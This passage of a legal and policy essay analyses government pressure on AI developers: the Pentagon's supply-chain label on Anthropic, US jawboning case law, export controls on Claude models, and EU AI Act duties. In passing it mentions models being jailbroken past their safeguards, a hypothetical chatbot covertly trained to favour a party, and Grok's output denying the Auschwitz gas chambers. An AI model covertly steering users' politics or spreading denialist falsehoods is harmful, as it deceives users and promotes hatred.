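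Each court's account of the motive has some support. Hegseth threatened the label before Amodei's public refusal and apparently would have dropped the threat if Anthropic had accepted the term, which fits the D.C. Circuit's view. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and the Pentagon's memorandum listed Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust. The refusal may explain why Anthropic lost its contract, but it doesn't easily explain an order to agencies with no military role.

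Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought that "manipulate" required deception or sabotage and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words describe different threats.

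Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force for now, while Lin's ruling has set aside the other one.

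### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin's order also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A customer that declines to buy withholds only its own money, but Hegseth also told Anthropic's other customers to choose between Anthropic and the military, even for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Lin concluded that the government was using its power to govern, not its power to contract, so the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply.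 She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

The formal label is closer to an ordinary purchasing decision than Hegseth's announcement was, because it concerns the military's own systems and the contractors that work on them. If a supplier's limits could stop a weapon from working, the Pentagon would have a good reason to keep its contractors from relying on that supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a national security risk, since a contractor could have agreed not to use Claude for military work even without that label.

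The government can also punish a company for its speech by declining to buy from it. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Under *Umbehr*, the answer is yes, at least for an existing contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

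### Permitted uses and opinions

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for surveillance and weapons, and didn't ask Anthropic to change Claude's opinions. An "all lawful uses" clause isn't a viewpoint mandate, because it applies equally to progressive and conservative suppliers. It isn't a safety mandate either, because it removes a supplier's precautions. The viewpoint problem comes from the alleged punishment of Anthropic's public arguments. Lin decided the case on retaliation and did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

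The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could still affect political conditions. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the developer's motive, an official might say the same about a model that declines to argue one side of a political question. The official would have to show a risk to national security, which is much harder for an essay than for a weapon. But a vendor negotiating over "ideological neutrality" would then risk a blacklist as well as a lost sale, which would make it more likely to change the model it sells to everyone.

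## When does informal pressure amount to a mandate?

Officials can also pressure a developer without a contract or a statute. This practice, called jawboning, often leaves no written rule for a court to classify by content or viewpoint, so American courts ask whether the official was persuading the company or coercing it.

### Three Supreme Court cases

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young readers. The commission could not ban anything, but its notices mentioned that it recommended obscenity prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. Max Silverstein, who distributed paperbacks for Bantam Books and other publishers, stopped selling the listed titles.

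In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers. It did not accept that Silverstein, the distributor, had cooperated voluntarily, because people rarely ignore an official's veiled threat to prosecute them. Rieders Travis, a law firm, notes that the Court considered the commission's authority, its communications and the distributor's reaction. The commission had also bypassed the courts, so no judge had decided whether the books were obscene.

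The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. She urged insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the NRA, a gun rights group, might harm their reputations. The NRA alleged that she went further in a private meeting with the insurance market Lloyd's of London. As the ABA Journal describes the allegation, she raised violations of insurance law, some of them technical and unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's then told its syndicates to end their contracts with the NRA.

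All nine justices agreed that the conduct the NRA alleged would be unconstitutional if true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise beliefs forcefully but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", as quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). Some of the NRA's insurance broke New York law, and Vullo was free to act against it. But she allegedly also offered insurers leniency on other violations if they cut off the NRA, whose views she opposed.

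Courts consider the official's authority over the company, the tone of the message, whether it mentions consequences, and how the company responded. No single factor is decisive, as The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains, and the lower court in the NRA's case erred by examining each allegation separately instead of considering the pressure as a whole. The NRA still had to prove its allegations, because the Supreme Court was reviewing a dismissal and therefore assumed they were true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out.

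*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks later, shows how hard it can be for people whose speech is removed to get even that far. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Judge Terry Doughty issued a broad order against the officials, and an appeals court narrowed it. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone.

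The plaintiffs lost because they lacked standing, the right to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains that most of them could not trace the removal of their posts to any government message, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Jill Hines, an anti-vaccine activist, had the strongest claim of past censorship but could not show a substantial risk that it would happen again.

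The case went back to Doughty, and the Trump administration had to defend a lawsuit whose claims it largely agreed with. The two sides settled in March 2026. Doughty accepted their consent decree, ending four years of litigation, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening five social media platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' own speech. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful if they don't threaten the platform.

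Missouri's attorney general announced that the decree acknowledged censorship by the Biden administration. DiResta replies that the decree only recites the plaintiffs' allegations and expressly states that it is not an admission. The decree also does not limit what CISA may ask of the developers of advanced AI models, even though the agency now helps design the government's testing programme for those models.

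### Pressure on AI developers

A conservative group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Donald Trump last. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the rankings. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) pointed to Trump's support for Israel, accused the company's chatbot of disregarding "objective historical facts" and requested all documents explaining the unfavourable ranking. He asked for "voluntary compliance", but he also cited his power to enforce Missouri's consumer protection law and suggested that Microsoft might lose its federal immunity as a neutral publisher. In a press release, his office called the letters a "demand".

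Large bipartisan groups of state attorneys general have also written to AI companies about child safety. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told leading companies to protect children from sexualised conversations with chatbots and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." That December, 42 attorneys general asked companies for safeguards, such as independent audits, against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and said that those without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law.

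The federal government has relied more on cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the administration's directives. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the part on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

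Ten days later, the White House phoned Anthropic and demanded that it disable its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within about 90 minutes. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that a formal export-control order arrived more than four hours after the call. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States, and in response Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. Amazon's chief executive had warned the Treasury Secretary that users could bypass the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

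Before the end of June, the White House also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

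| Episode | Authority over the company | Tone | Consequences mentioned | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri's letters about Trump | Can sue under consumer protection law | Hostile, despite the word "voluntary" | A deception claim and lost immunity | Unclear |
| Letters about child safety | Can sue under state law | Stern | Legal action | Several added protections for teenagers, though they also faced lawsuits |
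| CAISI agreements | None of its own, but its parent department controls exports | Cooperative | None announced | Signed |
| Phone call to Anthropic | Export controls | An urgent demand | Officials had threatened export controls weeks earlier | Disabled the models after the formal order |
| Request to OpenAI | Export controls | Polite | None reported | Limited the release for about two weeks |

Missouri's letters most resemble the allegations in *Vullo*. An official with the power to sue objected to an opinion and mentioned what the companies stood to lose. Ignoring the letters would not make them harmless, because *Vullo* also forbids attempts at coercion.

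The child-safety letters also contain threats, but warning a company to stop breaking the law is an ordinary part of an attorney general's job. These letters are easiest to defend where they describe conduct that state law already forbids. Sexual conversations with children are a much clearer target than "delusional" outputs. The attorneys general were worried about chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness, but a later official could also apply the word "delusional" to a chatbot's answers about vaccines or a stolen election.

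CAISI's agreements look like persuasion if a court considers only their text. But lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that testing under Trump's June order may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it is not a regulator, so a developer has less to fear from refusing it.

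The request to OpenAI is harder to judge. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so it might have agreed anyway. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just signed that order when he told Altman he wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the new model. When OpenAI launched the model more widely in July, a White House official denied having cleared it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying "no such permission is required or granted".

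A court that followed *Vullo* would consider the whole situation, including what had just happened to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the Anthropic order who called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and said companies would not "screw with the White House". If other developers drew the same conclusion, a later request could work as a threat without mentioning any penalty.

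### Coercion and viewpoint are separate questions

An official's aim does not determine whether pressure on a company is coercion or persuasion. Suppose a model is giving out instructions for making nerve gas, and a governor threatens to block the developer's new data centre unless the developer fixes the problem by evening. The governor is coercing the developer, even though almost everyone would share the governor's aim. If a senator instead posts that chatbots should be kinder to the senator's party, and neither has nor claims any power to punish developers, the post is lawful persuasion despite its partisan aim.

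Jawboning law deals mainly with how officials apply pressure, but what they want still matters. Law & Crime reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and that a court must also ask how the coercion violated a speaker's rights. The governor might be exceeding the powers of the office, but a judge who thinks the state could openly require models to refuse nerve gas requests has less reason to call the threat censorship.

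Informal pressure can be unlawful even when its aim is legitimate. Rhode Island was allowed to ban obscene books, but its commission still lost its case because it had frightened distributors without letting a court decide which books were obscene. A threat about "dangerous" answers has the same problem if the developer responds by blocking lawful answers too.

This law largely doesn't cover partisan persuasion. A president with millions of followers may be able to shift a chatbot's politics just by complaining about it. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to keep the government from influencing models' opinions, but courts could hardly close it without stopping elected officials from criticising companies.

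The order against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish a government's motives. The government's stated reason was security, and no official is known to have demanded that Claude change its opinions. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who complained that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". It also reports that Anthropic had used a cybersecurity expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". The source suggested that if the company couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough to make everyone feel "safe, secure and happy". It is hard to see how a change of attitude would make the models more secure. The government lifted the controls after two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic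 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to security, politics or both.

Each party tends to notice jawboning when the other does it. Earlier in 2025, the Republican congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls Bailey's complaint "logically opposite" to Jordan's, because Bailey thought chatbots were not censoring enough when the subject was Trump. Bailey's office had also sued Biden officials in *Murthy*. Anyone who thinks those officials coerced platforms by complaining about posts should be at least as troubled by a letter that cites the power to sue. Democrats who defended the complaints as persuasion can consistently object to Bailey's threats, but not to his merely criticising a chatbot.

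### Does safety work need informal requests?

Officials who work on AI safety have good reasons to make informal requests. Amazon warned about Fable on a Thursday and the government acted the next day, whereas a formal regulation can take months or years. Testers also need to tell developers privately about weaknesses that would help attackers if made public. If every such conversation could lead to a lawsuit, cautious officials might stop warning companies.

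This is a strong argument against banning informal contact, but it doesn't justify threats. Officials could keep most of the benefits if they published their requests, named the legal authority behind them and let companies refuse without penalty.

Publishing the government's requests would probably discourage the most partisan ones, since few officials would want voters to read them. Requests for security work are harder to publish. Trump's June order classifies the benchmarks for hacking ability, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the testing framework that followed as "built behind closed doors". Outsiders therefore cannot easily confirm that testers looked only at hacking. The government could at least disclose that it made a request and what kinds of ability it tested, and release the details once the developer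 had fixed any weakness.

Naming a legal authority can itself be threatening, as Bailey's letter shows. It helps only if the law requires what the official is asking for, because the company can then check the law and go to court if it disagrees. Missouri's consumer protection law doesn't cover how a chatbot should rank presidents. An official with no such authority should say so in the request.

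A right to refuse is the most important safeguard and the hardest to make credible. The June order describes the testing framework as voluntary, yet administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Whichever account is right, a developer that hears officials complain this way about a voluntary arrangement will probably assume that refusing is risky.

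### Why users and developers rarely sue

EFF notes that jawboning isn't always obvious to the people it affects. Someone whose post disappears from a social network can see that it is gone, but a chatbot's user never sees the answer the model would have given before an official called the developer. Even a user who discovered the call would have the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. A court would want evidence that the official caused the change and was likely to cause another, but developers constantly adjust their models for their own reasons.

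Developers know about the pressure and can show an injury more easily, but they have more to lose by suing. They may want government contracts, export permission or a smooth relationship with a regulator. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply chain label, but by then the government had already cut ties with it. A company that has received only a polite request usually risks less by complying than by fighting.

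Winning damages is difficult too. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, the appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted. The NRA could bring that claim only because a federal statute lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. There is no general equivalent for federal officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* adds that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office or administrations change.

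A developer may be able to get a court order against state officials quickly. Media Matters, a liberal group, reported in 2023 that advertisements on X were appearing beside extremist posts. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, responded by demanding the group's documents under a consumer protection law. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the demand because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A developer could make a similar argument if an official followed up a letter like Bailey's with a formal demand.

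### What a remedy could look like

According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the White House proposed in its March 2026 legislative framework for AI that Americans be able to seek redress from the federal government when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide. The groups support that principle but think the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy conflicts with it, because the cost of an investigation can make a company change its product even if the FTC's legal case is weak.

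In June, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced a much more detailed bill, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026). Cruz has criticised both parties for jawboning. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) reports that he compared Brendan Carr, Trump's head of the Federal Communications Commission, to "a mafioso" for pressing the broadcaster ABC over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel.

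The bill would let people sue federal agencies and employees who coerce, or try to coerce, an AI provider into adding, altering or removing content that its system generates. Its list of relevant factors resembles *Vullo*'s but also includes whether the official said the message had no legal force and whether the company acted against its own policies. Successful plaintiffs could recover compensation and legal costs but not punitive damages. The government would normally pay what a losing employee owed, unless the employee had acted wilfully.

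Two provisions address the difficulties in *Murthy*. If the government asked a court to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the court could first give the plaintiff 30 days to obtain evidence and extend this once by up to 30 more. Agencies would also have to log their communications with AI providers about what the providers' systems may express. The log would help users discover government pressure, but it would leave out classified information, which probably includes many of the conversations about dangerous capabilities.

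The bill restricts only federal officials, so it would not have made Bailey's letters unlawful. It would let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents, so Missouri could challenge a federal official for the kind of pressure its own attorney general had applied. Congress could fix this by applying the same standard to state officials.

A more basic problem is that the bill protects only "lawful expression protected by the First Amendment". If courts decide that a model's answers are not protected speech, an official could threaten a developer over its chatbot's opinions without violating the act. Congress could avoid this by protecting any answer that would be lawful if a person had written it. Officials could still act against fraud or criminal threats.

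## What does European law demand of a model's behaviour?

European judges would decide most of these disputes by asking whether a limit on speech is proportionate to a legitimate aim, because they have no flat rule against viewpoint discrimination. The main AI law they would have to test is the European Union's AI Act, which covers any developer whose system produces output that people use in the EU.

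A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the Act on July 27, 2026. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The four articles that matter most for chatbots already apply.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from | Maximum fine | Effect on opinions |
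|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Document the model and summarise its training content | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Almost none |
| 50 | Tell people about AI and label some of its output | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% | Adds a label to some political content |
| 5 | Don't manipulate people harmfully or generate fake nudes | February 2025, or December 2026 for fake nudes | €35 million or 7% | Small, unless regulators read "manipulation" broadly |
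| 55 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% | Possible, through risks to "society as a whole" |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and a large company faces whichever limit is higher. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine developers under Articles 53 and 55 until August 2026.

### Documents and labels

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build products on the model, and have a policy for obeying copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* adds that developers must follow an official template for the summary. The template covers where the data came from, not what the documents argue, which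 might ease an American court's concerns about making a company describe itself on a government form.

Article 50 requires a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI unless this is obvious. Generated text, pictures, audio and video must also carry a mark that software can detect. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until December 2 to add the mark.

The rules on visible labels come closer to politics. A business or other organisation that publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists politics, public health and environmental protection among these matters. In American terms the text rule is content-based, since an article about an election needs a label and a short story doesn't. But it treats both sides of a debate alike,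 so articles for and against nuclear power need the same label.

The exceptions depend on who is publishing and how. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper will meet these conditions more easily than a small campaign group that publishes automatically. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, an evidently satirical deepfake still needs a notice, but the notice must not spoil people's enjoyment of it.

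### The ban on fake nudes

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The EU's ban is narrower than Minnesota's, which can penalise a company that tried to prevent misuse. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer may not sell a system intended for making such images. If a system has other purposes, the developer breaks the ban only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Refusal training and filters can count as safeguards, so a developer that takes proper precautions is not automatically liable when a determined user gets past them.

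The regulation also avoids some of the objections that xAI raised in Minnesota. Consent makes an image lawful, and the ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A realistic picture of a shirtless governor would probably be lawful, because the listed body parts include female breasts but not a man's chest. xAI's example of two politicians as sumo wrestlers is less clearly lawful, because the list includes exposed buttocks and an absurd setting does not exempt an image if the body looks real. The ban has no general exception for satire.

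### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

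A chatbot that makes an honest case for higher taxes doesn't meet these conditions, even if it changes a reader's vote. The Commission's guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. The guidelines also describe harm as physical, psychological or financial, which easily covers encouraging self-harm but not persuading someone to vote for a party that others dislike.

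The ban could still affect some political content. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines apply the ban on subliminal techniques to those that shape people's values and opinions, as well as those that influence decisions. The think tank calls this criterion "highly subjective" and suggests that unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest could be illegal. That is a fair worry about the guidelines, but the Act requires a distorted decision and significant harm for the ban to apply. The think tank also notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm in the Act's sense.

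If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to favour one party, the developer could not easily rely on the exception for lawful persuasion, because the chatbot would not be explaining its objectives. Whether the developer meant to deceive anyone might not matter, since the guidelines do not require human intent. The FTC's proposal on hidden steering would probably cover this chatbot too, but a European regulator would have to identify a serious harm as well as the secrecy. That requirement makes Article 5 the safer of the two rules for ordinary political slant.

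### Risks from the most capable models

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

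The Act does not specify what a model should refuse. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. The experts who led the work on its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial online copy, lists four risks that every signatory must consider:

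- **Weapons:** the model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

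Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". The chapter's examples include major accidents, non-human welfare, democratic processes, discrimination and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". They also include freedom of expression, so a developer should consider whether its model refuses too much.

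The first three named risks have little to do with opinions. Article 55 would probably lead a developer to make its model refuse detailed help with biological weapons, the first of the eight test cases. The developer could also filter the training data or verify who is using the model. Because developers can choose among these measures, legitimate research is easier to protect than it would be under a law that forbids particular answers.

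### Could these duties reach opinions?

Harmful manipulation is harder to separate from politics, because a model's persuasion of millions of people may distort democracy or be part of it. The chapter's definition focuses on technique, especially personalised influence over long conversations that people cannot reasonably detect. A developer can test for this by measuring how well a model persuades people towards each side of an issue. If the model is equally able to covertly persuade people to support or oppose a carbon tax, the risk is the same either way.

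The phrase "society as a whole" has no such limit of its own. A regulator could argue that harsh criticism of immigration radicalises people, or that criticism of the police endangers public security. But as the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows, the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Much weaker models can write an essay against immigration, so the essay alone would not qualify as a systemic risk.

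These criteria are the best answer to the fear that Article 55 is a general power over opinions. They work less well for "false" or "radicalising" content, since advanced models could produce either in enormous quantities, and somebody would then have to decide what was false or radicalising. The developer decides first, but it has to report its assessment to the Commission and has an incentive to anticipate what officials want.

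EPD, a pro-democracy group, asked in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) for the Code's list of risks to name threats to elections more explicitly. Its examples include fake messages that discourage people from voting and personalised political advertisements that manipulate voters' preferences. A message with the wrong polling date is false and can keep someone from voting. But every campaign tries to change voters' preferences, so a rule about the advertisements would restrict ordinary politics unless it applied only to those that use deception or hidden influence.

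Some companies thought the Code already did too much. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the broad list of social risks. Companies that don't sign must still show the Commission some other way of complying, so xAI's signature doesn't prove that the list is harmless.

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint, that EU law does too little about slanted answers. They define communication bias as systematically favouring certain social, cultural or political perspectives, and argue that EU law addresses it mostly as a by-product of rules with other purposes, none of them designed for models that might influence people's worldviews and votes. They are probably right about the law's design, but a direct ban on favouring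 a perspective would need a neutrality test that nobody has managed to build. They also suggest using competition policy, which avoids that problem by giving users a choice of models without requiring officials to grade answers.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) found in *Prompt Governance* that both the EU Code and President Trump's order on "woke AI" treat system prompts as something for governments to examine. They also reviewed 287 papers and concluded that researchers disagree about how reliably system prompts control models. For a regulator looking for political bias, an instruction to be impartial is therefore weak evidence that a model is impartial.

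### How proportionality works

If a regulator used the AI Act against opinions, a developer could rely on two documents. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share information and ideas. It binds 46 countries, including every EU member. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedom and binds the EU's own institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law.

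Neither the Convention nor the Charter makes the right to expression absolute. Under the Convention, a limit must have a basis in law and serve a listed aim, such as national security, public health or the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that the limit must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate to its aim, and be supported by relevant and sufficient reasons from the state. The Charter has a similar test and adds that a limit must respect the essence of the right.

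*Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) shows that a ruling on free expression can depend heavily on judgments about local conditions. Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. British authorities seized copies and prosecuted him for obscenity, although the book circulated freely in several other European countries. The Court said that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but ruled against Handyside. It reasoned that national authorities were better placed to decide what was needed to protect young people's morals, and gave them some discretion, known as the margin of appreciation.

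In later cases the Court left states much less room to restrict political speech. A law forbidding chatbots to criticise a president would almost certainly fail, because sparing a politician from criticism is not a pressing social need. European law can therefore reach the same result as American law in an easy case without adopting the American rule. The outcome is less predictable in harder cases, because a judge may decide that an opinion is dangerous enough to suppress.

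The EU's legislators used this method to defend the new ban on fake nudes. They accepted that it interferes with freedom of expression but argued that it is proportionate, citing victims' dignity and privacy and the ban's narrow limits. They did not need to argue, as Minnesota did, that a rule about the content of pictures is content-neutral. Their case is weakest on realistic satire, for which the ban has no exception, but a court could uphold the ban in general and still protect an unusual political image.

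### Holocaust denial and other denial

The seventh test case, a rule that a model must not deny the Holocaust, is viewpoint-based by any ordinary definition. European law still accepts such rules, for reasons that don't extend to every historical dispute.

The French philosopher Roger Garaudy wrote a book in the 1990s that disputed the Holocaust. French courts convicted him of denying crimes against humanity, defaming Jews as a group and inciting racial hatred. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint without a full hearing on the merits. For the denial itself, it relied on Article 17 of the Convention, which stops people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. The Court found that Garaudy's real purpose was to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse its victims of falsifying history. It therefore did not need to weigh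 his freedom to deny the Holocaust against the harm.

Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" in speeches in Switzerland in 2005. He didn't dispute that massacres and deportations had taken place, but denied that they amounted to genocide. A Swiss court convicted him of racial discrimination. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by ten votes to seven. It found that he had spoken about a matter of public interest without calling for hatred, and that tensions in Switzerland did not justify a criminal conviction.

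The Court distinguished Holocaust denial mainly by its context, rather than by the strength of the historical evidence. It said that in the countries whose laws it had upheld, denying the Holocaust inevitably implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, even when the speaker presents it as neutral research. Critics can reasonably object that this ranks one people's suffering above another's, but the approach stops governments from treating every officially recognised historical fact as a reason to punish dissent. Requiring models to endorse a parliament's position on the Armenian genocide would be hard to defend after *Perinçek*.

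*Garaudy* is an imperfect precedent for chatbots because Garaudy himself had a purpose, while a model may deny the Holocaust because of a training error, against its developer's wishes. Article 17 makes little sense against a developer that never wanted to attack anyone's rights. A state would do better to argue under Article 10 that the answer harms people whoever caused it, and that a duty to prevent such answers is a smaller burden than a criminal conviction.

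International human rights law is less settled on this question. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, bars interference with holding opinions but allows limits on expressing them if those limits are set by law and necessary for a purpose the article lists. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted the conviction of a Holocaust denier because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. But in 2011 the committee advised that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. A ban on inciting hatred against Jews through Holocaust denial would fit both positions better than a general ban on false claims about history.

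### Grok in Paris and Brussels

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus and not for mass murder, an old claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok later wrote that the answer was wrong. The Paris prosecutor's office added the statements to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview.

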